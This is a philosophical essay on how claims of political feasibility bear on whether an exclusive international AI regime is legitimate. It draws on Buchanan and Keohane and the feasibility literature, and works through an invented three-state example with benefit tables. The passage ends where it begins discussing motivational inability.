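# Feasibility and refusal: which alternatives count when judging an exclusive AI regime

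## How a claim about feasibility decides a comparison between institutions

In political philosophy, an option is feasible if an agent or group of agents could bring it about. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from roughly this definition and then ask when we are justified in thinking that we could bring something about. Philosophers disagree about the answer. The disagreement matters in practice because people use claims about feasibility to end discussions. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, points out that once we judge a proposal infeasible, we normally stop considering whether to pursue it and think it right to stop.

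International proposals about artificial intelligence rely heavily on claims about feasibility. Developers train the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, on large numbers of advanced chips, and few countries have enough of these chips. Some proposals would build on that fact. Under an exclusive AI regime, some states may develop frontier AI and others face restrictions. An inclusive AI regime would be open to all states and apply the same rules on frontier development to each. Defenders of an exclusive regime often concede that it is unequal but argue that no feasible alternative would do better. Their argument therefore depends on which alternatives belong in the comparison. A powerful state's refusal to join an inclusive regime may seem to remove that regime from the comparison.

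### Ideal and nonideal theory

John Rawls distinguished ideal from nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory describes what justice would require if people complied with it. As May (2021) explains in *Why Strict Compliance?*, this assumes that the institutions of Rawls's model society are perfectly just and that everyone acts as justice requires in upholding them. Rawls also assumed favourable conditions, meaning a society developed enough to make justice achievable. Nonideal theory drops one or both assumptions and is about what to do when some people do not comply or conditions are bad. Rawls spent most of the book on ideal theory because he thought nobody could understand the more pressing problems systematically without it.

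*Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) reports critics' complaint that a theory of full compliance lets us recognise a failure to comply but does not tell us how to respond to one. Institutions that suit a world of full compliance may also be useless in the actual world, and vice versa. Alan Hamlin, in *Political Feasibility* (E-International Relations), observes that designing just institutions for people who all want justice may be a very different task from designing them for people with mixed motives. For example, an arms control treaty among states that always kept their word would need no inspectors. Among actual states, a treaty without inspectors is closer to that ideal but works worse than one with them. So we cannot find the best arrangement for the actual world by copying as much of the ideal as we can.

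Valentini works through three cases of what people ought to do when others are not doing their part. Sandra is rich and lives in an unjust society. She gives away her fair share, the amount that would end poverty if everyone in her position gave the same, but nobody else gives. She could help many more people at little cost to herself, and many of us would say that she ought to. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform. The campaign needs more campaigners, and extra hours from him would add little, so perhaps he owes no more than his five. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but the protest would succeed only if enough others joined, and none will. Protesting alone would achieve nothing and earn him hostility, so it is not obvious that he ought to protest at all.

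In each case other people fail to do their share, but the answers differ because Sandra, Hugh and Jason differ in what they can still bring about. Valentini doubts that a single principle covers all such cases and suggests only that people should do what is reasonably within their power. Even that modest conclusion presupposes some view of what is within a person's power, so nonideal theorists have to ask what a person can do. Lawford-Smith (2010), in *Feasibility constraints for political theories*, defends ideal theory against much of the criticism but still holds that a theory meant to guide action must take feasibility seriously. G. A. Cohen thought that principles of justice do not depend on facts at all, but he accepted that facts matter when we decide what to do. On his view, an arrangement could be more just than any we can reach, and being out of reach would not make it less just.

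Assuming, as nonideal theory does, that some states will not cooperate does not settle what is feasible. Valentini treats the argument over feasibility as one of the things people mean by "ideal versus nonideal theory", but Southwood separates the two, and the separation is worth keeping here. Ideal and nonideal theorists disagree about the assumptions that go into a theory, such as whether everyone complies, while a feasibility requirement applies to the demands that come out of it. Someone may therefore assume that a certain government will break a rule, and plan accordingly, while still believing that the government could keep it. Showing that the government could not keep the rule takes a further argument.

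Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, considers whether a picture of perfect justice can serve as a benchmark for judging which of two arrangements is more just, or as a target for long-term reform. We can also set those uses aside here, because an alternative to an existing or proposed institution is something we could have in its place. An arrangement that nobody could bring about is therefore not an alternative, however well it might serve as a benchmark.

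### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The best-known standard for assessing international bodies that incorporates this idea comes from *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, which make rules and penalize those who break them. An AI regime with rules on who may train which models would be the same sort of body.

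They use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule. A legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and those under its rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. Legitimacy is the central issue for an exclusive AI regime because the regime would tell some states to do without a technology that others go on developing. The restricted states will want to know why they should treat that as more than a demand from the strong.

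Legitimacy in this sense requires less than justice. People disagree too much about global justice for any institution to win common support if it had to be fully just, and progress towards justice depends on having working institutions in the meantime. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that legitimacy is simply a matter of state consent. They propose three substantive criteria rather than a purely legal test.

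Minimal moral acceptability comes first, and it requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, by which they chiefly mean violations of the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. They set the bar low on purpose and warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution just because it can carry it out. An institution's ability to provide some good does not show that it commits an injustice by failing to provide it. The warning applies to any argument from feasibility, so proving that chip-rich states could run an inclusive regime would not by itself prove that they owe one to anybody.

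Integrity concerns whether an institution does what it professes to do. The main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food imports. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the most damning charge was that UN oversight bodies had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures. An AI regime that promised restricted states a share of the benefits and then withheld it would fail in the same way, even if no better regime were available.

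The remaining criterion is comparative benefit. Buchanan and Keohane treat all three criteria as "counting principles", a term they borrow from Rawls. An institution has a stronger claim to rule the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them. The complete standard also gives weight to the continuing consent of democratic states and to openness to outside scrutiny.

### The comparative benefit clause

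The reasoning behind comparative benefit is instrumental. We have reason to support global institutions because they provide benefits we could not otherwise get, and that reason weakens if a different institution could provide much more. For Buchanan and Keohane, however, an alternative casts doubt on an institution's legitimacy only if it would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, is accessible without excessive transition costs, and meets the minimal moral standard.

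The word "significantly" rules out a rival that would do only slightly better, because legitimacy is not the same as peak efficiency and stability has a value of its own. Buchanan and Keohane name no threshold, but they say that if an institution keeps performing below its potential when it could take steps to improve markedly, we have reason to think its managers are incompetent or not serious about its purpose.

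Transition costs are what we lose in moving from the present arrangement to another. For an AI agreement, they might include months without inspections between one treaty lapsing and the next taking effect. These costs depend on the starting point. Before any regime exists, they may be no higher for an inclusive regime than for an exclusive one. After ten years of exclusive rules, with staff, supply contracts and military plans built around them, the transition costs of moving to the same inclusive regime could be much higher. A judgement made early can therefore differ from one made late, even if the terms of both regimes stay the same.

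The moral condition is simpler. Suppose an arrangement would slow dangerous AI development very effectively by locking up engineers without trial. Even if its benefits were large, nobody could cite it to show that a milder regime falls short.

Buchanan and Keohane never define "feasible". It could mean achievable without undue cost, and Southwood lists a 2004 book by Buchanan among the works that understand it this way. But that reading fits the 2006 clause badly, because it would make much of the clause's condition about excessive transition costs redundant. Southwood separately objects that whether a proposal is very costly and whether it is infeasible look like different questions. A very costly option can deserve serious thought when every alternative costs more.

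Buchanan and Keohane's use of the word elsewhere offers a second clue. They reject the idea that global institutions must be democratic in the way states are, and they describe worldwide liberal democracy as "unfeasible" because no global political structure exists to support it, there is no worldwide public, and people do not even agree that global government is needed. These are soft constraints, facts that make success less likely but can change, as opposed to hard constraints, such as laws of nature, which rule an option out entirely. So Buchanan and Keohane seem ready to call something infeasible when the social conditions for it are missing and show no sign of arriving. Their remarks on global democracy leave unclear whether a government's refusal to sign a treaty also makes an option infeasible. A government could end its refusal by deciding to sign, whereas no single government could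 create a worldwide public by deciding to.

The gap matters more because Buchanan and Keohane use the word again when they explain why their three criteria are not strictly necessary. They allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might fail one or two of the criteria and still be legitimate. This could happen if there were no feasible and accessible alternative, if life without any institution would be grim enough, and if the institution had the resources and the political will to correct its fault. They imagine an institution that lacks integrity but gives important protection to basic human rights, where every alternative to relying on it would be even less acceptable.

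A finding that no alternative is feasible therefore helps an institution in two ways. It rebuts the charge that something else would do significantly better, and it meets one of the conditions for excusing other defects, including defects unrelated to benefit. The excuse has limits, since making trade gradually freer would not excuse a body that abused human rights. Still, defenders of a flawed institution gain a great deal by calling the alternatives infeasible, and they can do so without saying what they mean by "infeasible".

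People also misjudge feasibility, and Southwood describes three common errors. We judge something infeasible because we think it is unlikely to happen, or because we think it is wrong. We also confuse one proposal with another, as when someone dismisses a carbon-neutral economy as infeasible when only a carbon-neutral economy without higher petrol prices is. The same confusion can arise in AI diplomacy. An inclusive regime that left the leading state's advantage untouched may well be impossible, and people could easily but wrongly conclude that any inclusive regime is impossible.

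Outsiders will often find claims about feasibility hard to check. Buchanan and Keohane concede that applying their criteria takes a lot of information, including about the likely effects of feasible alternatives, and that an institution may withhold it. They propose that if an institution persistently withholds what outsiders need to assess it, outsiders may presume it illegitimate, much as a buyer may suspect a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. The same suspicion seems fair when the members of an AI regime announce that no wider agreement could be verified but keep the technical evidence to themselves. This presumption does not help when everyone knows the facts and people disagree only about whether to call the option feasible.

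### North, East and South

A small invented example isolates that kind of dispute. Three states, North, East and South, are considering an agreement on frontier AI. North and East hold the advanced chips, and South has none. The states are discussing four arrangements, and a single number represents the total benefit of each to everyone, including the benefit of avoiding accidents.

| Arrangement | Benefits to all | Position |
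|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | Results if the talks fail |
| Exclusive regime | 60 | North and East may develop frontier AI; South faces restrictions |
| Inclusive regime | 85 | Open to all three on the same rules; North refuses |
| Inspection of every computation on Earth by next month | 95 | Nobody can do it |

The numbers are totals and don't show who gets what. The example assumes that all four arrangements meet the minimal moral standard and that neither regime would be costly to reach from where the three states now stand. It also assumes that North has the money, the chips and the legal power to take part in the inclusive regime, and that its government understands the proposal but prefers to keep its lead. Under these assumptions, feasibility is the only condition of the clause still in doubt.

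Hardly anyone would count the fourth arrangement against the exclusive regime. It would produce 35 more, but no state or group of states could inspect every computation on Earth within a month, however hard they tried. If options like that counted, the inclusive regime would also fall short, by 10, and so would practically any institution, because we can nearly always imagine an impossible one that does better. The clause therefore needs some feasibility condition.

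The inclusive regime is a harder case. If it counts as an available alternative, the exclusive regime falls 25 short of it. That is more than half of the 40 by which the exclusive regime improves on having no agreement, so the shortfall is hard to regard as insignificant, and the regime's legitimacy is in question under the comparative benefit clause. If North's refusal has made the inclusive regime infeasible, the only remaining comparison is with no agreement, and the exclusive regime passes easily, with 60 against 20. South faces the same restrictions and the exclusive regime delivers the same 60 in both cases.

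Both answers have some merit. South's government is deciding this month whether to go along with the exclusive regime, and it may get 60 or 20 but has no way of choosing 85. On the other side, North's unwillingness is all that keeps the three states from getting 85, and North is one of the two states that the exclusive regime favours. The inspection scheme, by contrast, could not be in place by tomorrow even if every government wanted it.

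The claim that "the inclusive regime is not feasible" can serve several purposes. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues against theories that reduce feasibility judgements to one function. We use them to rule options out as impossible, so that nobody has an obligation to pursue them. We also use them to rank options by their chance of success, to predict what will happen, and to decide whom to blame when something does not happen. North's refusal is good evidence for the prediction that the inclusive regime will probably not come about while this government holds to its position. It may also affect the ranking, since a negotiator with limited time has a better chance with the exclusive regime.

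The comparative benefit clause requires the first of these uses. An alternative that is merely unlikely or lower in the ranking is still an alternative, and Buchanan and Keohane do not say how likely a rival must be before it counts. Even if North's diplomats are right that the inclusive regime will not happen, their forecast does not show that it belongs with the inspection scheme. Should South, or anyone else judging the exclusive regime, compare its 60 with 85, or only with 20? The answer depends on how a state's unwillingness to do something affects whether it is feasible.

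## Hard constraints, soft constraints and change over time

We need a test of feasibility to say whether North's unwillingness removes the inclusive regime from the comparison. Most later writers start from or argue with the test Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed. Its two parts are whether an agent could bring something about at all and how good the agent's chances would be.

Under the binary test, it is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by a particular action in particular circumstances only if doing so conflicts with no hard constraint. Under the scalar test, outcome O1 is more feasible for agent X than outcome O2 is for agent Y if X's attempt to bring about O1 would be more likely to succeed than Y's attempt to bring about O2, given the soft constraints.

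*Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) explains that X and Y stand for agents, which may be individuals or corporate bodies such as governments. X and Y can be different agents, so we can compare what North and East could do together with what all three states could do. We also need to specify the action φ and the circumstances Z. North could help bring about an inclusive regime by signing a treaty but not by giving a speech in favour of one, and the same signature might achieve nothing while East was fighting a civil war.

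Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts logic, the meanings of our concepts, metaphysics and the laws of nature as hard constraints. It is logically impossible, for example, to give every citizen more than the average income, or every member of a treaty more than the average number of chips. She adds constraints that hold only for a time or for a particular agent. A builder cannot exceed this year's absolute limits on money and workers, even by begging and borrowing, but those limits may change next year. The scheme to inspect every computation on Earth by next month fails for this kind of reason. Perhaps no law of nature forbids it, but nobody could find the inspectors and equipment in a month.

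Her soft constraints are mostly economic, institutional and cultural. A capitalist economy, for example, makes socialist reforms less likely to succeed but not impossible. For an AI regime, soft constraints might include laws that protect trade secrets, or a tradition of secrecy in the agencies that would have to admit inspectors.

### Lawford-Smith's definition, step by step

Lawford-Smith begins with the common-sense idea that an outcome is feasible if something can bring it about. Political outcomes come from what agents do or fail to do, so she then requires an agent who can bring the outcome about. The agent can be a group. A fruit-pickers' union could pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rotted, even though no individual could. She excludes crowds that have no way of deciding together, because one willing picker among unwilling strangers does not make a group that can pick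 the grapes.

The third step explains "can". Some agent must have an available action with a probability above zero, however small, of producing the outcome. The union easily passes this test. The problem is that a lone picker may pass too. If we assign zero probability only to things we are certain cannot happen, one person working as hard as possible has some minute chance of clearing the vineyard.

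The fourth step adds a period of time. Australians who have not registered cannot vote this minute, but it would be odd to call their voting in the next election infeasible when all they need to do is fill in an online form. In symbols, with the period understood:

BF(O) if and only if ∃A such that P(O | A) > 0

An outcome O is binary-feasible if some agent has at least one action A that gives O a probability above zero. Hard constraints can stop the agent from performing A or stop A from producing O.

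Lawford-Smith also wants a feasible outcome to be reasonably stable. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that stability looks like a desirable feature of an outcome and not part of its feasibility. We can balance a spinning top on its point, for example, even though a nudge will knock it over. The disagreement matters little if we say how long we want the outcome to last. An inclusive regime that survives for ten years is a different outcome from one that collapses in a week, and the first is harder to achieve.

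Her last step replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number:

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here max A is the best action anyone has for producing O. To judge how feasible it is to break a window, we should consider throwing a brick at it, not staring at it. The result lies between 0 and 1, so we can say that the union has a far better chance of clearing the vineyard than the lone picker does.

The formula takes the action as given and leaves open whether anyone will perform it. Lawford-Smith applies this "if the agent tries" condition only to the agent whose options we are assessing, and treats other people's motives as soft constraints on that agent. In her example of North Koreans moving to Australia, the change is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, who could easily lift the restrictions on leaving the country. It is not very feasible for Australia, which could hardly take the emigrants in while he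 keeps the restrictions. In the same way, the inclusive AI regime may be highly feasible for North and barely feasible for South, so we cannot say how feasible it is without specifying for whom.

### Ranking options instead of deleting them

The binary test resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Lawford-Smith thinks philosophers have relied on it too heavily. A strict test risks ruling out very good outcomes that someone could have achieved, but a test lenient enough to avoid that risk rules out hardly any serious proposals, since few people propose things that contradict the laws of physics.

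She would rather treat feasibility as one consideration among several. A long shot can be worth pursuing if success would be good enough, while a small improvement may need to be close to certain. An outcome with no chance at all is never worth pursuing, so the binary test keeps a minor role in ruling such outcomes out.

To apply this to North, East and South, suppose the exclusive regime has a 0.9 probability of success and the inclusive regime 0.7. Each probability assumes that all the states the regime needs try to set it up. If an attempt fails, everyone gets 20, the same as with no agreement.

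| Regime | Chance of success if tried | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.9 | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 |
| Inclusive | 0.7 | 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 20 = 65.5 |

The exclusive regime is more feasible, but the inclusive regime is still the better one to attempt. This doesn't depend much on the inclusive regime's chance of success being exactly 0.7. If it succeeds, it adds 65 to the 20 that everyone would have anyway, so its expected value exceeds the exclusive regime's 56 as long as its chance of success is above 36/65, or about 0.55. This comparison assumes that North attempts the inclusive regime, which it is refusing to do.

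The risk of failure narrows the exclusive regime's shortfall from 25, when we compare the two regimes as finished institutions, to 9.5, when we compare attempts to build them. The comparative benefit clause concerns whether an alternative would do significantly better, but it doesn't specify which figure to use. An attempt at the exclusive regime improves on no agreement by 36, and the 9.5 shortfall is about a quarter of that gain. A critic could still call the shortfall significant, but with less confidence.

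Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, calls the two kinds of comparison evaluative and prescriptive judgements. In an evaluative judgement, we rank outcomes as if we could have any of them for certain, and the inspection scheme comes first with 95. In a prescriptive judgement, we decide what we ought to do given the constraints we face. Gilabert wants to keep the evaluative ranking even when its top option is out of reach, partly because we may be able to reach it later.

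Some philosophers turn the probability back into a yes-or-no answer by setting a threshold. Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan (2007) required a reasonable probability of success if the agent tried. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, assumes a threshold of at least 50 per cent, though she is open to a higher or lower one. Both regimes pass at 0.5, but only the exclusive regime passes at 0.8. The higher threshold therefore rules out the option with the higher expected benefit before anyone has compared the two.

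Gilabert opposes setting a fixed minimum probability of success for an option to count as feasible. He imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck at the first attempt. Your chance is 1 in 52, far below any plausible threshold, yet you plainly ought to draw a card. Lowering the threshold as the stakes rise would build our view of what is worth doing into our verdict on what is feasible, so we could no longer weigh one against the other.

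Expected benefit is not the only reasonable basis for a choice. Gilabert describes workers deciding whether to strike for a 10 per cent raise, which they are very likely to get, or a 20 per cent raise, which they are very unlikely to get. Workers in severe poverty have good reason to ask for 10 per cent, while better-off workers can reasonably take the risk of asking for 20. South might reason like the poorer workers, since the inclusive attempt has a 30 per cent chance of failing and the exclusive attempt only 10 per cent. Gilabert suggests that when we can't estimate the chances and the stakes are extremely high, it may be best to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule doesn't help here, because both attempts have the same worst outcome, 20.

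### Feasible now and feasible later

An agent's chances can change, sometimes through its own actions. Lawford-Smith separates what an agent can do now from what it could become able to do by using abilities it already has. For example, someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class today. Every country could take steps now that would lead to a carbon-neutral world if all the others took similar steps, but Lawford-Smith denies that this is enough to make carbon neutrality feasible. That condition leaves out how hard it is to get countries to act together.

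Gilabert concludes that we can have what he calls dynamic duties as well as ordinary ones. An ordinary duty requires us to achieve something in our present circumstances, whereas a dynamic duty requires us to change those circumstances so that we become more able to achieve it later. Workers' movements, for example, first campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and safer workplaces.

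If only soft constraints prevent a good outcome, we should respond to "we can't do that yet" by asking what would have to change. States that say nobody can currently verify an inclusive AI regime might have a duty to fund better verification methods, or to train inspectors from countries without chips.

Gilabert illustrates the reasoning with four positions. We are at P and can move directly to Q or S. S is better than Q, and R is better than both, but we can reach R only from Q. If we consider only the next move, we will choose S and never reach R. A party leader invited into a governing coalition might face this choice. Joining would win some reforms now, but on terms that made deeper reform unlikely for years, while waiting might let her party lead the next coalition.

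An AI version of the example shows how much depends on the time we allow. The numbers now stand for benefits per year. S, the exclusive regime, is worth 60; R, the inclusive regime, is worth 85; and Q, a joint inspection body with no limits on development, is worth 45. After a year at Q, the states have one chance to move to R, and if they fail they stay at Q.

Over two years, S yields 120 and Q yields 90 plus 40 times the chance of reaching R, so Q is better only if that chance is above 0.75. Over four years, S yields 240 and Q yields 180 plus 120 times the chance, so Q is better if the chance is above 0.5. Two governments that agree on every fact could therefore choose differently if one expects to lose office in two years and the other plans for a generation.

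Gilabert warns that the indirect route has its own dangers. The intermediate stage may violate people's basic rights, become entrenched, or carry a serious risk of catastrophe. The last danger applies to Q, because a major accident could happen during a year of inspections without limits on development. If that risk is serious, S may be the better choice.

Wiens argues that the contrast between feasible now and feasible later is confused, because an outcome we could reach in twenty years by a complicated route starting today is already feasible. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies with the history of same-sex marriage in the United States, where support rose from 12.6 per cent in 1988 to 54.9 per cent in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s and high feasibility in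 the 2010s, and that it would be wrong to say it was highly feasible all along by a long route.

The example supports Silva on degrees of feasibility, but Wiens was writing about feasibility as a yes-or-no matter. Gilabert thinks the disagreement is about terminology, and he seems to be right. Most of it disappears once we specify when the judgement is made and by when we want the outcome. In 1988, legalisation by 1990 had very poor prospects, but legalisation by 2015 had better ones. The claim that an inclusive AI regime is not feasible needs both dates too, since it may be true for next spring but false for the next decade.

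A more practical worry about long periods is that we can't see far enough ahead. Wiens and David Miller both doubt that anyone can judge the feasibility of distant goals, since the later steps depend on people whose choices we cannot predict. Silva agrees about goals centuries away but thinks we can sometimes judge feasibility a few decades ahead. Legislators can pass "sunrise" laws, which take effect many years after the vote and meet less resistance because the people who would object have time to adjust or will be gone by then. In 2017, for instance, the French government decided to ban the sale of petrol and diesel cars by 2040.

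An AI treaty could use the same device, starting with exclusive rules but committing its members to opening frontier development to everyone on equal terms after a fixed number of years. Silva notes that sunrise laws work best where later majorities cannot easily repeal them, as with amendments to the US Constitution. A treaty that North could leave on a few months' notice would offer much weaker protection. AI also changes so quickly that a twenty-year forecast about it deserves less trust than one about car sales.

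### Feasibility and cost

Southwood reads Buchanan's 2004 book as using "feasible" to mean achievable without undue cost, whether moral or material. Juha Räikkä and David Miller use the word the same way. Räikkä and Buchanan mean costs that really are out of proportion, whereas Miller judges costs by the agent's own outlook, so an option is too costly if it would require people to act against their fundamental values.

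The two versions could give opposite answers about North. Under the first, the inclusive regime would be infeasible only if the burden of joining really were too great. Under the second, a government could call it infeasible because that government had made technological supremacy part of the national creed.

Besides objecting that a costly option need not be infeasible, Southwood raises two further problems with defining "feasible" as "achievable without undue cost". The first is that if "achievable" means "feasible", the definition is circular, and if it means something else, that other meaning is the account of feasibility we were looking for. The second comes from his work with Matthew Lindauer on how people use the word. People resist calling a very costly thing feasible, but they may stop resisting once somebody states the costs openly. This suggests that people often use "infeasible"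 to hint at a cost, and that cost is not part of what the word means.

Stemplowska borrows G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and costliness. Carrying a friend on a bicycle from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult, but it isn't costly if you like the friend. Kissing a frog is easy but, for most of us, costly. She thinks feasibility depends on difficulty, not costliness. Lawford-Smith treats even great effort as separate from feasibility, because she is concerned with the chance of success once someone has chosen to act. Putting all your money on black at a casino takes hardly any effort, yet the chance of doubling it is slightly under one half.

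The comparison should therefore count the losses from transition separately. Suppose the exclusive regime has been running for ten years and delivers its 60 without further risk. An attempt to replace it with the inclusive regime still has an expected benefit of 65.5, including the chance that it fails and leaves everyone at 20. If lost inspections and broken contracts reduce that benefit by 10, whether or not the attempt succeeds, the net benefit is 55.5 and the states should stay where they are. If they reduce it by 3, the net benefit is 62.5 and the states should try, with the break-even point at a loss of 5.5.

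The chance of success is 0.7 throughout. Someone who called the expensive transition "infeasible" would hide that it loses by only 4.5, and might never look for a cheaper way to make the change.

Wiens disagrees with Lawford-Smith about much else, but he also keeps moral judgements out of feasibility. If a society could reach greater equality only by authoritarian means, he would call greater equality feasible and then ask whether it was worth achieving by those means.

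### What we can reach from present resources

Wiens's own account starts from the production possibility frontier, which in economics marks the limit of what an economy can produce with its existing labour, materials and methods. Wiens widens "resources" to include everything people use to change their society, such as money, technology, institutions and motivation. On this account, an outcome is feasible only if we could bring it about with the resources we have, or with others we could obtain by converting and investing those.

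He makes this precise by describing each possible world at a given time with four items, ⟨r, v, c, s⟩. Here r is the total stock of resources, and v covers the ways of converting one resource into another, as when a government spends money to train officials. The third item, c, covers the causal processes by which people use resources to produce results, and s is the resulting social or political state.

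An outcome is feasible if it occurs in at least one possible world that meets two conditions. We must be able to attain that world's resources by converting our present stock in the ways available to us, and its causal processes must be consistent with how the actual world works.

The account captures a problem we miss if we check constraints one at a time. Wiens imagines a goal that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. We might be able to supply each of these separately but not all together, because resources spent on one are no longer available for another. An AI regime could face the same problem. It would need both inspectors and tamper-resistant hardware, and the best hardware designers may be the people the inspectorate most wants to hire.

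North already has the means to take part in the inclusive regime, so on Wiens's account only its motivation is in question. Wiens counts limits on motivation as constraints only when they make people incapable of choosing an option, not whenever people fail to choose it.

Wiens's account has no degrees of feasibility, so an option with a probability of 0.9 counts as no more feasible than one with a probability of 0.7. He accepts that such probabilities matter when we choose a policy, but he doesn't call them feasibility. Someone who holds his view could do the whole calculation that gave 56 and 65.5 and object only to the word "feasibility".

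His condition is also only a necessary one, as he says himself, and Southwood shows why it isn't sufficient. There is surely some world, reachable from this one, in which Southwood wins ten different lotteries in a single day, but nobody would call that feasible. Southwood and Wiens have argued together that an outcome isn't feasible if it could come about only by a fluke.

Flukes are also a problem for the binary test. Stemplowska points out that a person with no medical training might, by extraordinary luck, make the right movements and repair a patient's heart. No hard constraint rules this out, but open-heart surgery is not a feasible option for an untrained host whose dinner guest collapses. Silva answers that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith always had intentional action in mind, which requires skill and knowledge as well as the physical ability to make the movements. This is a sensible repair,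 but it adds a condition that is not in the formula P(O | A) > 0. The scalar test needs less repair because it gives the untrained surgeon a score very close to zero.

If the three states in the example tried to create the inclusive regime, they would succeed seven times out of ten by ordinary negotiation. Their success would not depend on the kind of luck needed for three governments that had never consulted one another to publish identical treaties on the same morning.

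### Is the line between hard and soft constraints real?

Hamlin objects that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith have only moved the difficulty, because we now need to know which constraints are hard and what counts as trying. Wiens goes further and challenges the distinction between hard and soft constraints. Money, institutions and culture can all change, but there are hard limits to how much of each we can obtain, even if we can't discover exactly where those limits are. Wiens therefore sees no good reason to let logic and physics rule options out while economic and institutional facts only lower their ranking.

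He also appeals to ordinary speech. In 2012 the Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan said that starting a continental free trade regime in 2017 was "not feasible" because conditions in Africa would not be ready. Jonathan surely did not mean that it was logically or physically impossible.

Silva's defence is that Wiens has found some hard constraints among the kinds usually considered soft. A plan that needs infinite money fails the binary test, as does a plan for a liberal democracy and a ruthless theocracy to govern the same people in the same territory. It doesn't follow that every economic or institutional obstacle is hard. The United States has the resources for a fairer and cheaper health system, and Silva attributes the failure to build one to political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could overcome.

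Silva adds that the relevant resources are those available to a particular agent, not the world's total. Volunteers with day jobs may have to choose between campaigning for health reform and for electoral reform, while a senator who wants to help a health bill pass needs only to vote for it. Likewise, we can infer very little about what North could do from the fact that South cannot build an inclusive regime with its own resources.

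Silva's argument against Wiens's demand that we consider goals together is only partly persuasive. He says it would be bizarre to deny that you can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday because you could not also cook all your other favourite dishes. He thinks we should assess each goal alone and consider combinations later, when we decide what to do all things considered. Hamlin instead emphasises that several actions may each be feasible although we cannot perform them all, and he regards this as a real question of feasibility.

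Silva's order works well enough for choosing between two AI regimes, since one would replace the other. Hamlin's point matters more within a single regime. If a treaty promises weekly inspections, rapid sharing of technology and strict protection of military secrets, its members may be able to keep each promise separately but not all three together.

The distinction seems to hold, then, but calling an institutional obstacle "hard" needs evidence. If negotiators say that no agency could ever inspect data centres without learning military secrets, they are claiming that no amount of spending on better methods would remove the obstacle. That is a much stronger claim than that no agency can do it today.

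### Which facts to hold fixed

On all these accounts, "feasible" has one meaning, or two if we count the binary and scalar kinds separately. On a rival view, it has many meanings, which differ in which facts we hold fixed. For example, the claim that participatory democracy is not feasible may well be true if we hold fixed the present parties, electoral system and state of public opinion, but it is almost certainly false if we hold fixed only the laws of physics. We could also hold fixed some deep facts about human nature and let everything else vary. On the many-meanings view, none of these readings is the correct one in every setting, and the proper response to "is it feasible?" may be to ask which facts are being held fixed.

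Different practical questions call for different readings. A small party that wants participatory democracy might ask whether to spend this year assembling a parliamentary majority for it. For this question, it makes sense to hold the other parties and current opinion fixed, and if these rule out a majority, the party has no duty to seek one. The same party might ask whether to spend the next twenty years changing people's minds. It would make no sense to hold public opinion fixed for that question, since that is what the party hopes to change.

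The view fits the AI example closely:

| Facts held fixed | Inclusive regime | Inspecting every computation by next month |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and the laws of nature | Feasible | Perhaps feasible |
| Also present staff, equipment and technology | Feasible | Infeasible |
| Also North's present policy | Infeasible | Infeasible |

The middle row is closest to Lawford-Smith's binary test, because she counts the absolute limits of a workforce or a budget as hard constraints for as long as they last. The bottom row treats North's policy as another such limit. Two diplomats could accept the whole table and still contradict each other about whether the inclusive regime "is feasible", because each has a different row in mind.

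A defender of a single meaning can answer that different questions need different information without giving the word "feasible" a new meaning each time. Lawford-Smith's account already varies the answer with the agent and the period, which covers much of the small party's case. But it fixes in advance that other agents' motives count and the agent's own do not, while the many-meanings view leaves this to be argued for each purpose. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* raises a related complaint, that Wiens's account and the one by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith both describe an agent's constraints from the outside and so give the agent little help in deciding what to do.

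Whichever side is right, anyone who calls the inclusive regime infeasible should say which facts they are treating as fixed. If North's decision to stay out is one of them, the claim means only that North will not join as long as it keeps to that decision.

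## When unwillingness counts as inability

Treating North's decision as fixed would make sense if North were unable to decide otherwise. Someone with a severe phobia, for example, may face no outside obstacle and still seem unable to bring herself to act. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of inability, called motivational inability, makes an action infeasible or merely unlikely. Most of their examples concern individuals, and the arguments are easier to follow in that form, so we start there before applying them to a government.

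### Will not and cannot

The fact that an action will not happen doesn't show that it is infeasible, however sure we are of the forecast. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) says he will not dance like a chicken during a lecture. He could easily do it, as most people could, but the chance that he will is close to zero. Southwood makes the same point about a state. Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, a tiny country in the Pacific, but an invasion would be perfectly feasible.

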